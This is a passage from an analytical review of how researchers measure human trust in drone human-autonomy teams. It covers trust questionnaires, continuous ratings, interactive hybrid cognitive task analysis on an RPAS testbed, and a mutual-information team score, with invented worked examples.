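Ficke and colleagues report two common criticisms of measuring trust with a single question. The first is that trust may have several parts, which one number cannot separate. The second is that people answer according to their own idea of what "trust" means. This second problem matters less when researchers compare one person's answers over time, provided that the person's idea of trust stays the same. But a single question is short enough to ask about each teammate separately. The camera operator can rate the navigator and the pilot in under half a minute, whereas completing the full Jian scale for both would take 24 answers.

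Researchers who script a failure know when it will happen, so they can also time the ratings around it. Ratings at minutes 11 and 13 would be 80 and 42, which captures the fall more accurately than eight regular pauses do. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), whose study Yang and colleagues also describe, collected only five ratings over some 20 successes and one or two failures, and still recorded a sharp decline after the failures. But if the question appeared only after failures, participants would soon learn that it signals a failure, so researchers need to ask at uneventful moments too.

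### A rating given while flying drones

A continuous rating lets the person keep working without a pause and change a number whenever her trust changes. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, developed one for a simulated search and rescue after a tornado in Houston. They analysed data from 28 people, who each flew four 12-minute missions with either four or eight drones. The participants looked for survivors and delivered water, food and medical supplies. Software recommended flight paths, switching between good and poor recommendations every three minutes without warning. A poor one might send a drone through smoke or out of the search area.

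Participants rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 (none) to 5 (total). The current rating stayed visible at the bottom left of the screen. Pressing T raised it by a point, B lowered it by a point, and G left it unchanged. Participants could press a key at any time, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds into the mission and 30 seconds after each report. If someone ignored the prompt for 60 seconds, a researcher reminded them aloud.

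The rating therefore had a resolution of about 30 seconds when people cooperated, and 90 seconds or more when they waited for the reminder. Hartzler and colleagues say that participants ignored the prompts too often, which weakens their method's assumption that the last rating stays valid until the next one. If the camera operator were using this rating, her 80 could remain on the screen until minute 13 or 14 while she dealt with the spoiled photograph, and the log would record high trust during the minute in which she lost it. A large drop also takes more key presses than a small one, so a busy person might stop halfway.

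Ratings were higher when the advice was better, averaging 2.98 in the first three minutes with good recommendations and 2.66 with poor ones. This compares missions that started with different advice, so it doesn't show that ratings fell within a mission when the advice got worse, which is the change a real-time measure is meant to detect. Only 15 of the participants reported noticing that the quality varied, and those who didn't notice a change couldn't report losing trust because of it.

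First impressions also seemed to last. When a mission opened with poor recommendations, participants rejected more of the good ones throughout. A questionnaire at the end could not have separated this early effect from the effect of the recommendations' average quality, since every mission contained six minutes of good recommendations and six minutes of poor ones.

Workload had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of trust in the recommendations, although they found only 83 per cent of the survivors in the harder missions, which had eight drones and a larger area, compared with 91 per cent in the easier ones. This would be expected if the ratings measure trust rather than busyness. However, the test was mild because participants reported only slightly more effort in the harder missions (57 against 51 out of 100, p = 0.057).

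Hartzler and colleagues also compared each response to a set of recommendations with the person's most recent rating. Participants opened and checked 81 per cent of the 841 sets, rejected 96 unread and accepted 23 unread. Unread acceptance was more common at higher ratings, and the overall relationship between rating and response was statistically significant. But 23 acceptances are few for five rating levels, and the test treats 749 responses from 28 people as if each came from a different person. A few trusting participants who rated everything highly and read nothing could produce the relationship even if nobody's behaviour changed with their own rating.

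The effect of the rating on the operator remains unknown. The researchers conclude that it caused minimal disruption, but participants gave ratings in all four missions, so there was no mission without the rating to compare. They acknowledge that the spoken reminders may also have added to the workload by an unknown amount. They plan to make the prompts more noticeable, which would probably improve the data but distract the operator more. For use in the field, they suggest a simpler choice between trust and no trust. Even the five-point version has no option for distrust, and adding a second rating for it would double the number of prompts.

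### Bias, and scales that disagree

All these schedules rely on the answers measuring the attitude without bias. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested this for the Jian scale in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* and found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered, so the bias could affect a large body of results.

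How much this bias matters depends on how researchers use the score. If it adds half a point to every answer a person gives, it cancels out when they subtract her rating at minute 10 from her rating at minute 15, but it still affects any judgment of whether she trusts the navigator too much, because that depends on the level of her trust. Bias can also hide changes near the top of the scale. A camera operator who starts at 6.8 out of 7 can report almost no increase, even if thirty correct altitude limits have raised her trust.

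Some bias in questionnaire answers comes from the situation rather than the wording of the questions. One limit of self-report that Ficke and colleagues list is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good to others. For example, a student who thinks the researchers built the navigator may be too polite to call it deceptive.

Different trust questionnaires may also measure different things, even when the same people fill them in. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jian scale with Chancey and colleagues' 2017 scale. The Chancey scale follows Lee and See's theory and asks about performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Across four experiments, 129 students filled in both scales and used a simple flight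 simulator, where an imperfect alarm helped them monitor the instruments.

Because the students filled in the scales several times, Yamani and colleagues could separate two kinds of agreement. The first is whether people who score high on the Jian scale also tend to score high on the Chancey scale. The second, which is the one that matters for tracking trust, is whether one person's two scores rise and fall together from trial to trial. The researchers fitted the same model at both levels and concluded that the scales are only weakly related. The Jian scale's trust items predicted all three Chancey factors, with small to medium effects, but its distrust items predicted none of them and accounted for most of the mismatch.

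The scales had also led to different conclusions in the original experiments. In one, students doing three tasks at once reported more trust on the Jian scale than students doing two, while the Chancey scale showed no difference. In another, a harder task lowered trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. A researcher who had used only one scale would have had no reason to doubt its result.

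*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires and a single question in a scenario where a robot assessed possible COVID-19 patients, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. This supports using the single question, since a long scale has little advantage during a mission if it picks up no more change. But equally sensitive instruments don't necessarily measure the same thing. A robot's errors probably lower both a person's opinion of its competence and their liking for it, so a scale for either would register the drop.

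Nearly all this evidence concerns one person with one machine. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, limit their review of trust measures to that arrangement and treat human-autonomy teams as a different case. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses these teams, starting from the premise that existing surveys, written for either human teams or automation, may not capture how trust behaves in mixed teams. An item such as "The system is dependable" does not cover whether the navigator answers the pilot's questions and ignores the camera operator's. The same volume of the proceedings contains a *Corrigendum* to the study (2025), so anyone who uses the study's results should check them against the correction.

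### Ratings as the standard for everything else

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for asking people, because trust is an attitude and only the person who holds it has direct access to it. The camera operator may stop trusting the navigator at minute 12 and have no occasion to act on this until the next target at minute 15. The log would contain no sign of the change during those three minutes, but she could report it if asked.

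People can report their own trust only imperfectly, because they have to notice a change in it, fit that change to a scale and be willing to report it. Kohn and colleagues describe trust as a latent variable, which researchers can only infer from evidence such as ratings. Bodily signals might avoid the limits of introspection, but researchers still have to show that a given signal reflects trust and not effort or alarm.

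Researchers usually check whether a real-time signal measures trust by comparing it with ratings. Hartzler and colleagues built their continuous rating partly for this purpose, and they argue that the usual questionnaires are poorly suited to it. A questionnaire given after a mission and a log from the middle of it cover different times, and trust may well have changed in between. The Jian scale mostly measures how trustworthy the system seems, while accepting a recommendation also depends on the risk involved. Hartzler and colleagues therefore expect Jian scores to correlate poorly with acceptance of recommendations, even if both measures work.

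This makes it hard to show that an objective measure is better than a questionnaire. Suppose a researcher computes a trust score from the team's messages, and it correlates with the camera operator's ratings at 0.5. The score may be inaccurate, the ratings may be inaccurate, or the two may measure different things, and she cannot tell which from the correlation alone. If she blames the ratings, she can no longer use their correlation with the score as evidence that the score measures trust.

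A higher correlation does not always help either. Random error in ratings limits how closely even a perfect measure could match them. If ρ is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences in trust, the highest correlation that a measure can reach without sharing the ratings' errors is

maximum correlation = √ρ.

With ρ = 0.64, the limit is 0.8. A message score that reached 0.85 in a large sample would have to reflect some of the ratings' errors as well as the trust. This could easily happen if a spoiled photograph made the camera operator both curt in the chat and harsh in her ratings for a minute. A model trained to predict ratings has the same weakness, because reproducing their bias improves its measured accuracy. Since the Jian and Chancey scales are only weakly related, a measure that correlates strongly with one may correlate poorly with the other.

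An experimenter can partly avoid relying on ratings by comparing planned events. She could have the navigator give one team a wrong altitude limit, and expose another team to a gust of wind that spoils the photograph just as badly. Both teams would have the same extra work and much the same frustration, but only the first would have a reason to trust the navigator less. If the message score falls after the wrong limit but not after the gust, that is evidence that the score reflects an attitude to the navigator. However, the experimenter is assuming that the wrong limit lowered trust. Some people may not have noticed it, or may have blamed the pilot, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them.

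Researchers can avoid the difficulty by making more modest claims. Without using ratings as the standard, they can show that a measure produces values more often than a questionnaire, interrupts people less, or better predicts whether the camera operator will check the next altitude limit. A measure with those advantages could be more useful in a cockpit than any questionnaire. But predicting her checks well would not make it a better measure of trust, since trust is only one of the things that affect whether she checks.

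## How does cognitive task analysis find what to measure?

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for finding out what people must know, notice and decide to do a task. Researchers can use it to choose which variables from a drone mission's log should go into a trust score. The RPAS testbed stores messages, control inputs, the aircraft's status and the state of its alarms, and much of this probably has nothing to do with what the camera operator thinks of her teammates. With CTA, researchers work out when a change in trust ought to alter what the team does, then look for the variables that would record the difference. They could instead train a statistical model to find whatever predicts people's trust ratings, but the model would pick up the faults of the ratings too.

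### Asking an expert about one incident

Cognitive task analysis normally starts with people who are good at the job. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) collects interview forms and advice for analysts. Hoffman tells analysts to read the manuals first so that they don't take up an expert's time with basic questions. In his own study of people who interpret aerial photographs, one such question would have been "What is limestone?"

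Manuals leave out much of what experts know. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Her rule worked, but nobody would put it in an official procedure, so an analyst could learn it only from her.

Experts asked a general question about their job are likely to repeat what the manual says, so analysts often ask about a particular incident. Hoffman's "recent case walkthrough" is a short version of the Critical Decision Method, an interview in which the analyst and the expert go over one incident several times. Suppose an experienced camera operator chooses to discuss a target whose first photograph failed. She first describes when it happened, what she was trying to achieve and what she did, step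 by step. The analyst turns this into a timeline. According to *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, the timeline should include what the person thought and perceived as well as outside events such as alarms. The operator corrects the timeline, and the analyst then takes her through it again, asking what information she needed at each point, where she got it, what she did with it and how the case compared with others she had seen.

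She might answer that the pilot usually confirms a new altitude within ten seconds, and that after twenty seconds of silence she starts preparing a second camera setting in case the aircraft doesn't change altitude. A display designer would conclude that she needs to see whether the pilot has read her message. A trust researcher would notice the second camera setting, because it may be a precaution against the pilot and the simulator could record it.

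Some of Hoffman's questions are already about trust. One asks how the expert knew whether to trust the guidance she consulted, and another asks for occasions when her own judgement differed from what the equipment indicated. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* describes work to develop CTA techniques specifically for people who work with machines, and calibrated trust is one of its ten themes for designers to support.

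The analyst uses the interviews to describe the task in terms of its decisions. *Design Methodology for Unmannded Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Team Coordination* (da Silva, Scott and Cummings, 2007) summarises the usual steps. The analyst maps the task, identifies the critical decision points, groups and ranks them, and works out which strategies people use for each one, which cues they use to recognise that a decision is due, and what they infer from those cues. For the camera operator, one decision might be whether to photograph now or ask for another altitude, with the altitude display and the pilot's silence as cues.

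### When there is no expert yet

Cognitive task analysis requires someone who has done the job well. On Hoffman's scale of proficiency, an expert makes unusually accurate and reliable judgements and can deal with rare or tough cases. He suggests checking expertise through career interviews, performance measures and ratings by colleagues, ideally more than one of these. If a machine does not exist yet, nobody can be an expert in working with it, and there are no manuals or past incidents to study.

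In *Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft*, Sushereba, Militello and colleagues had to envision the work of crews on a family of aircraft that the US Army was planning. When a system doesn't exist yet, researchers can interview experts on the nearest existing systems. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-centered command and control of future autonomous systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems in four groups, using the results from one group to prepare the interviews with the next. Such experts know the missions well, but they may have little idea what it's like to work with a teammate that makes its own choices.

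Nehme, Scott, Cummings and Furusho proposed another way in 2006. In *Generating requirements for futuristic hetrogenous unmanned systems*, they introduced hybrid CTA, in which the analyst starts from a mission goal or a description of a scenario and derives the operator's tasks from it. The method has four steps:

1. Write a scenario task overview.
2. Draw an event flow diagram.
3. List the situation awareness requirements, meaning what the operator has to be aware of.
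4. Draw decision ladders for the critical decisions.

The product is a list of the information that a display should give its operator.

Scott and Cummings (2006), in *Cognitive Task Analysis for the LCS Operator*, applied these steps to a single operator on a future warship who would control four underwater vehicles with help from an aerial drone. They first divided the mission into planning, execution and recovery, and listed the tasks in each. In one task, an underwater vehicle surfaces to scan the shoreline, and its software flags a picture as a possible target.

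The event flow diagram puts such tasks in order, using three kinds of block. A loop repeats until a certain event ends it. For example, if the drone that relays the vehicle's picture is out of range, the vehicle waits and tries again at the next scheduled time. A decision requires the operator's judgement, such as whether the picture shows the target. If she says yes, the vehicle stays and watches; otherwise, it resumes its search. A process is an ordinary step in which she uses the interface. Each block has a code (the judgement about the picture is D3), so a designer can trace any later requirement back to the event that made it necessary.

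The third step is to sort the operator's needs into what she must perceive, understand and predict. She has to perceive that the drone has left its station, understand which vehicles are now out of contact, and predict which will miss their next scheduled transmission.

A decision ladder shows one decision in more detail. Rasmussen (1986) introduced decision ladders using the example of a power plant control room. Boxes stand for mental work, such as observing or comparing, and circles stand for what the person knows as a result. The left side of the ladder goes up from noticing that something needs attention to understanding the situation, and the right side goes down from a chosen goal to a plan and an action.

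In the drone task, the camera operator's ladder might start with a message from the pilot that the aircraft will pass the target at 2,800 feet. She looks at her camera settings, realises they don't suit this altitude, and works out that the photograph will fail. She weighs changing the settings against asking for a different altitude, and decides she wants 2,200 feet. On the way down the ladder, she plans her request and sends it. An experienced operator might see "2,800" and type the request at once. The ladder allows for such shortcuts, which people take when a response is well rehearsed or time is short.

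Trust might produce shortcuts too. When the pilot replies that it is descending to 2,200 feet, an operator who trusts it could go straight to setting the camera, while one who doubts it would go back to observing and watch the altitude display until it reads 2,200. From the ladder, a researcher could then choose to record the time between the pilot's reply and the operator's first change to the camera. Hybrid CTA was developed to design displays, so there was no reason to use ladders this way.

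### From one operator to a team

Hybrid CTA originally dealt with one operator at a time. In *Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions*, Massie, Nehme and Cummings (2007) applied it to mine clearance and surveillance. They noted where operators would probably have to share vehicles, but left the requirements for collaboration to later work.

In the same year, da Silva and her co-authors extended the method to teams. They analysed what happens after an enemy shoots down one of a team's drones. The mission commander decides whether to send a replacement and which drone to use, the operator who controls that drone plans its route, and the operator who lost a drone decides when to take over the new one. Each person has a separate decision ladder, and the analyst joins the ladders into one diagram. A single ladder would show much of this coordination only as its last box, "execute procedure".

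The analyst then looks for boundary objects, which are things that several people use for different purposes, and lists what each person has to know about them at each step. The aircraft's altitude would be one in the RPAS task. The pilot needs to know the exact altitude and the navigator's limits, while the camera operator needs to know the altitude and whether it is still changing. The list could help researchers study trust because it shows where one person depends on information that only another can supply. But da Silva and colleagues left a full evaluation to future work and warned that dependencies between team members might be hard to understand and represent.

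### The four steps of interactive hybrid CTA

Researchers at Arizona State University and Clemson University adapted hybrid CTA in 2023 to find variables for a real-time measure of trust and distrust. They called their version interactive hybrid CTA (IhCTA) and applied it to the RPAS testbed. They chose a hybrid method because they also wanted to study future groups of several human-autonomy teams, for which there are no experts. For the existing testbed alone, they could have interviewed experienced operators, since many people had flown it.

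The first step is to divide the work on each target into three phases. The information phase begins when the navigator plans a route and ends when the navigator has sent the others what they need to know about the waypoint. In the negotiation phase, the pilot sets an airspeed and altitude and reports them to the camera operator, who may ask for different values. By the end of this phase, the aircraft should be flying steadily and still be outside the target's effective radius, the area within which the camera operator can take the photograph. The feedback phase follows and ends when the camera operator tells both teammates that she has a good photograph. The team repeats the three phases for every target until it reaches the last waypoint or runs out of time.

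Each phase has a goal, which helps an analyst recognise when something has gone wrong. For example, if the aircraft enters the effective radius while the pilot and the camera operator are still discussing the altitude, they have not met the goal of the negotiation phase, even though they have not yet spoiled a photograph.

In the second step, the analysts draw an event flow diagram of each teammate's information processing, with symbols for actions, decisions and knowledge states. Arrows marked "yes" and "no" lead away from each decision. Near the end of work on a target, for example, the navigator waits for a message that the photograph is good. If the message arrives and more targets remain, the navigator updates the route and returns to the information phase. If the aircraft leaves the effective radius before the message arrives, the navigator goes back to the negotiation phase and waits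 for the aircraft to return. The camera operator's diagram has a different loop for this problem, in which she asks the pilot to fly back.

The third step is to combine the diagrams and mark the intersections, where the teammates' activities overlap or depend on each other. At a communication point, one teammate could pass trust or distrust to another in a message. At an interaction point, a teammate could do so through an action. For example, a pilot who doesn't change altitude when the camera operator asks can give her a reason for distrust, even without sending a chat message.

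In the fourth step, the analysts make action tables, which link the actions at each intersection to variables in the testbed's database. The data cover communication events, control inputs, aircraft status, and warnings and alarms.

### One failed photograph in the log

Suppose a hidden experimenter plays the pilot, and the camera operator needs a lower altitude than the pilot has chosen. The times and altitudes in the table are invented, but its variables could come from the testbed's four kinds of data.

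| Time | Event | Phase | Variables that would record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The navigator sends the target's altitude limits and effective radius | Information | Sender, recipients, time and text of the message |
| 14:20 | The pilot tells the camera operator that it will fly at 2,800 feet | Negotiation | Message data, altitude setting |
| 14:30 | She asks for 2,200 feet | Negotiation | Message data, camera settings |
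| 15:10 | The aircraft enters the effective radius at 2,800 feet | Feedback begins | Altitude, airspeed, distance to target |
| 15:20 | She takes a photograph, which is no good | Feedback | Camera input, camera settings, altitude, result |
| 15:25 | The pilot starts to descend | Negotiation overlaps feedback | Altitude setting, altitude |
| 15:40 | The aircraft leaves the effective radius | Back to negotiation | Distance to target, absence of a success message |
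| 15:45 | She asks the pilot to return | Negotiation | Message data |
| 17:30 | The aircraft re-enters the radius at 2,200 feet | Feedback | Bearing, altitude, distance to target |
| 17:40 | She takes a good photograph | Feedback | Camera input, result |
| 17:45 | She tells both teammates | Feedback ends | Message data |

Alarm states belong in every row, because an alarm at 14:35 could explain why the pilot was slow.

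A researcher can combine these variables to calculate other quantities. The pilot took 55 seconds to act on the request, the aircraft spent 30 seconds within range at the wrong altitude, and the team got its good photograph 140 seconds after the bad one. To calculate the pilot's delay, the researcher has to know that the control input at 15:25 was the pilot's response to the message at 14:30. The database stores the message under the camera operator and the control input as a change to the pilot's settings, and the intersection between the two diagrams links them.

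The analyst needs a separate phase column for each teammate, because teammates may be in different phases at the same time. At 15:25 in the record, the team is negotiating an altitude while trying to take a photograph. The navigator may already be sending information about the next waypoint, which belongs to another target's information phase.

### What changed from the original method

IhCTA focuses less than the 2006 hybrid CTA on what an operator needs to know and more on how teammates affect one another.

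| Hybrid CTA | IhCTA |
|---|---|
| Scenario task overview | Keeps it, with three phases for each target |
| Event flow diagram | Draws one for each teammate and adds knowledge states from the decision ladder |
| Situation awareness requirements | Leaves them out |
| Decision ladders for critical decisions | Has no separate ladders |
| No equivalent | Finds intersections between the diagrams |
| No equivalent | Links actions to recorded variables |

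Leaving out the awareness requirements makes sense when nobody is designing a display, but the analyst may then miss data needed to interpret trust. In the failed photograph, the camera operator might excuse the delay if she could see that the pilot was dealing with an alarm. If she couldn't, she might conclude that the pilot was ignoring her. The messages and flight data could be identical in both cases. An analyst who had listed what she could perceive would know to record what was on her screen.

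The missing ladders matter for a similar reason. IhCTA's diagrams include knowledge states, but its action tables attach variables to actions. Trust and distrust are more like knowledge states than actions, so the method can measure them only through the camera operator's next action.

### The link to trust is a hypothesis

None of the four steps measures trust. An analyst who marks the altitude request as an intersection is proposing that trust or distrust will change what happens there. This reasoned proposal is easier to criticise than a model's automatic selection of variables, because anyone can ask why the request should matter. But the proposal could be wrong, and more careful diagrams would not reveal the error.

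In a Wizard of Oz experiment, some variables also reflect the experimenter's behavior. If the script tells the experimenter to delay the descent, the log will contain a slow response, a failed photograph, extra messages and a second pass, whatever the camera operator thinks of the pilot. A score built from these variables could change sharply when the scripted distrust begins, even if her attitude hasn't changed. To learn about her attitude, a researcher needs variables that she controls, such as how early she sends her request and whether she waits for the altitude to settle before touching the camera. These should preferably come from a target where the pilot behaves normally again. IhCTA finds such variables but doesn't separate them from the ones the experimenter controls.

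The analysts also chose the intersections knowing how the experimenters planned to spread distrust, and their definition of a communication point refers to those manipulations. This suits an experiment, which needs to record the moments when the manipulation should have an effect. But we can be less sure that the same variables would work with a real software pilot, which might lose people's trust in ways nobody scripted.

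The term "intersection" also takes on a broader meaning when the analysis is first used. In the third step, an intersection is a place where one teammate depends on another, or where an action could spread trust or distrust. In the case study, the researchers count any combination of the teammates' states, such as the pilot turning right while the navigator sends a route, and they find over a hundred. Some are obviously important. For example, if the camera operator takes a photograph while the aircraft is climbing, the altitude may no longer suit her settings. Others may be coincidences. Including them all makes a researcher less likely to miss something, but the task analysis then narrows down what to measure less than it was supposed to.

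Interviews could help test the choice of intersections. After a mission, a researcher could show the camera operator a timeline made from the log and ask her when she began to doubt the pilot, much as in Hoffman's walkthrough. The analysts' choice gains support if she mostly names moments they had marked, but if she names the pilot's odd wording three targets earlier, they have missed something. Her memory may be unreliable, but it would be evidence from outside the diagrams. The published account of IhCTA describes no such interviews, though they are possible even with many participants. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, reports a project in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through simulated emergencies and answered questions about their decisions after each one. One practical difficulty was getting a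 large team of interviewers to use the same technique.

### Agreement, labour and new tasks

Two competent analysts can draw different diagrams of the same mission. One might treat "set the altitude" as a single action, while the other divides it into reading the request, checking the navigator's limit and entering a number. The IhCTA researchers don't report how many people drew their diagrams or how closely those people agreed, and their description leaves some room for disagreement. They say the information and negotiation phases overlap when, for example, the pilot requests the next waypoint while the camera operator takes a photograph. But by their own definition, taking the photograph belongs to the feedback phase, so an analyst who followed the definition would code that moment differently from one who followed the example.

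Researchers could measure agreement by having two analysts mark intersections independently. If one finds 40, the other finds 36, and 28 appear on both lists, the analysts agree on 58 per cent of the 48 different intersections. To judge whether that is good enough, the researchers could compute the trust score from each analyst's list and compare the results. If the two scores rise and fall together, the disagreements are harmless, but if one falls after the failed photograph and the other stays level, the result depends on who did the analysis.

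The analysis is also laborious, even when it covers only one operator. In *Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis* (2012), Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues designed an interface for one person supervising a cargo drone and two scouts. They identified 28 high-level tasks, which became 91 blocks in the event flow diagrams and led to 50 situation awareness requirements, in addition to what they learned from the decision ladders. The processes, loops and decisions they count among the 91 blocks add up to only 73, which suggests how hard it can be to keep track of such an analysis. Massie and colleagues ended up with 135 information requirements.

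This problem is worse for teams because the analyst has to consider combinations of activities. If each of three teammates can be doing any of five activities, there are 125 combinations. With a fourth teammate there are 625, and with two three-person teams there are 15,625. Many would never occur, but the analyst still has to decide which of the rest matter. This is a serious obstacle for the future groups of teams that the IhCTA researchers had in mind when they chose a hybrid method.

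A new task requires a new analysis. The information, negotiation and feedback phases describe how this particular team photographs targets. A surgical team with a robotic assistant would have different phases and dependencies, and a different database. Changes within a task may need less work. Massie and her co-authors based their event flow diagrams on what a vehicle was doing rather than its type, so that the same diagrams would apply whether one operator supervised all the vehicles or two divided them. Similarly, the diagrams for the RPAS testbed might still apply with a faster aircraft or a better camera. They would need redrawing if the pilot's software began to read the camera settings and choose a suitable altitude by itself, because the request at 14:30 and the delay after it would no longer occur.

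## How is a trust and distrust score computed from team activity?

The score for each pair of teammates was computed from variables identified with interactive hybrid CTA (IhCTA). Every teammate was given a code for each second of the mission, and the codes were added together. The score measured how much the pair's activity had in common with the whole team's activity, and it was expected to fall after someone spread distrust.

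Such a score doesn't require anyone to answer questions, so it avoids the interruptions of ratings. But it measures how people's actions fit together, not trust directly, and so far there is very little evidence that this reflects what the camera operator thinks of the navigator.

### Turning a mission into codes

In any second, each teammate is in one of a fixed set of states, and each state has a numeric code. The IhCTA paper doesn't list its codes, so the ones here are invented. The navigator gets 0 when silent and 1 when sending a message. The pilot gets 0 for steady flight, 2 for a turn and 4 for a change of altitude. The camera operator gets 0 for waiting, 6 for adjusting the camera and 12 for taking a photograph.

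| Second | Navigator | Pilot | Camera operator | Camera operator + navigator | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (sending) | 0 (steady) | 0 (waiting) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 (sending) | 2 (turning) | 6 (adjusting) | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 (silent) | 2 (turning) | 6 (adjusting) | 6 | 8 |

The pair's total records what two teammates are doing at the same moment, and the team's total records this for all three. The case study calls these combinations intersections, using the term broadly. The totals are only labels, so a higher total doesn't mean more of anything. With these codes, each total can come from only one combination, so a 9 always means that the navigator is sending, the pilot is turning and the camera operator is adjusting the camera.

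The method comes from earlier work on the same testbed. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, a study of all-human and human-autonomy teams, separately tracked changes in the team's communication, its controls and the vehicle. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues used the same three layers to study how teams recover from failures. They coded 39 components every second, 21 of them controls, and chose the codes so that every combination added up to a different total. The vehicle's speed, for example, had one code each for speeding up, slowing down, holding steady and setting off an alarm. For chat, they used only when people sent and read messages, so "Thanks, got it" and "Are you sure about that?" would get the same code.

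### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how varied a sequence of states is. If a variable X is in state x for a share p(x) of the time, its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Suppose a researcher records only whether a pair is active. If the pair is active half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two states. If it is active a tenth of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because a guess of "inactive" would usually be right. If it is always or never active, the entropy is zero. The maximum rises with the number of states. *Parsing Neurodynamic Information Streams to Estimate the Frequency, Magnitude and Duration* sorts the brain activity of two people into three levels each, giving nine combinations and a maximum of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

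Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here p(x,y) is how often the two states occur together, and p(x) p(y) is how often they would if the variables were unrelated. H(X,Y) is the entropy of the combinations. If the variables are unrelated, the fraction is 1 for every pair of states, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0.

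As an invented example, one could observe 60 seconds of a mission and record whether the camera operator and the navigator are in contact and whether the team is preparing a photograph.

| | Preparing a photograph | Doing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Pair in contact | 24 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Pair not in contact | 6 seconds | 24 seconds |

Each row and each column adds up to 30 seconds, so if contact and preparation were unrelated, every cell would hold 15 seconds, or a quarter of the time. Each of the two 24-second cells holds 0.4 of the time and contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.27 bits. Each of the two 6-second cells holds 0.1 of the time and contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about −0.13 bits. The total is about 0.28 bits.

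In a later minute, the four counts are 18, 12, 12 and 18, and the same sum gives about 0.03 bits. In both minutes, the pair was in contact for 30 seconds and the team spent 30 seconds preparing a photograph, so a count of messages or of time spent talking could easily miss the difference. Mutual information falls because the contact no longer coincides with the team's preparations. The data would look roughly like this if the camera operator had stopped consulting the navigator when it mattered.

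The IhCTA researchers call a pair's mutual information with the team its "influence", which overstates what the formula measures. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the pair affects the team or the team affects the pair. It also doesn't show whether the association is positive or negative. If the four counts were 6, 24, 24 and 6, so that the pair was mostly in contact when the team was *not* preparing a photograph, the result would still be 0.28 bits.

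Other work gives some support to the idea of influence. *Measuring Real-Time Team Cognition During Team Training* (Gorman, Grimm and colleagues, 2020) aimed to detect significant changes in a team's communication as they happened, and used mutual information to find whose behaviour drove them. *Communicative Influence* (Reitman, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) used influence to assess how people solve problems together. In an earlier test of that use, groups of three students wrote a program over a video call, and one student, picked at random, controlled the screen. That student's speech had more mutual information with the group's problem-solving talk than the other students' speech, even after the analysis adjusted for how much each person talked. This is decent evidence that the measure responds to a person's role, but it is not evidence about trust. In the same data, influence had no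 detectable relationship with how the students rated the collaboration.

### How long is a second?

The IhCTA paper reports a value for every second, but mutual information is an average over many seconds, and a single second contains only one combination of states. There are two common ways to get a value for each second, and the paper doesn't specify which one it uses.

Grimm and colleagues calculated entropy over a moving window of the latest 120 seconds, updated every second. If the IhCTA score works the same way, a change in the camera operator's behaviour at minute 12 would not show fully in the score until minute 14.

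Chance also affects a score computed over a short window. Two unrelated variables rarely look perfectly unrelated in a small sample, so their estimated mutual information is usually above zero. With four pair states and eight team states in 120 independent observations, the average error is about 0.13 bits, more than four times the 0.03 bits in the example. Successive seconds of a flight are far from independent, so the real error would be larger. The error also grows with the number of states a team passes through, so a team could score higher simply because it passes through more of them.

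The other way is to estimate how often each combination occurs over a whole mission, then take the logarithm of the frequency of each second's combination. This responds at once, but a researcher can calculate it only after the mission ends, unless the frequencies come from earlier flights.

### What happened in two teams

The researchers predicted that spreading distrust would result in less influence over time. They illustrate the score with graphs from two teams.

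In the first team's mission before distrust spread, the pilot and navigator had a consistent influence on the team's state, and the camera operator and navigator had a consistently moderate to large one. In a mission after distrust spread, the camera operator and navigator's influence was considerably smaller, and the pilot and navigator's was larger. In the second team, the navigator spread distrust to the human camera operator partway through a mission, and the influence of those two fell during that mission.

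So the prediction held for one pair in each team and failed for another pair in the first. The researchers reasonably describe the first result as a tradeoff, but they hadn't predicted one. Their account also leaves out the pilot and camera operator. With three pairs, some drop is likely even if distrust has no effect. If each pair's score were equally likely to rise or fall, and the pairs were independent, at least one would fall in seven missions out of eight. The pairs aren't independent, because each teammate belongs to two of them, but the problem remains. The test would be stronger if the researchers named the pair in advance.

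The paper reports no statistical test, no results for the other teams and no comparison with trust ratings. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose these two teams. The researchers present the graphs as example uses of a metric and describe the approach as a foundation for developing others, so it would be unfair to call the graphs a failed validation. But the graphs don't show whether either camera operator came to distrust anyone, and they can't support the claim that the score measures trust or distrust.

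### The pair is part of the team

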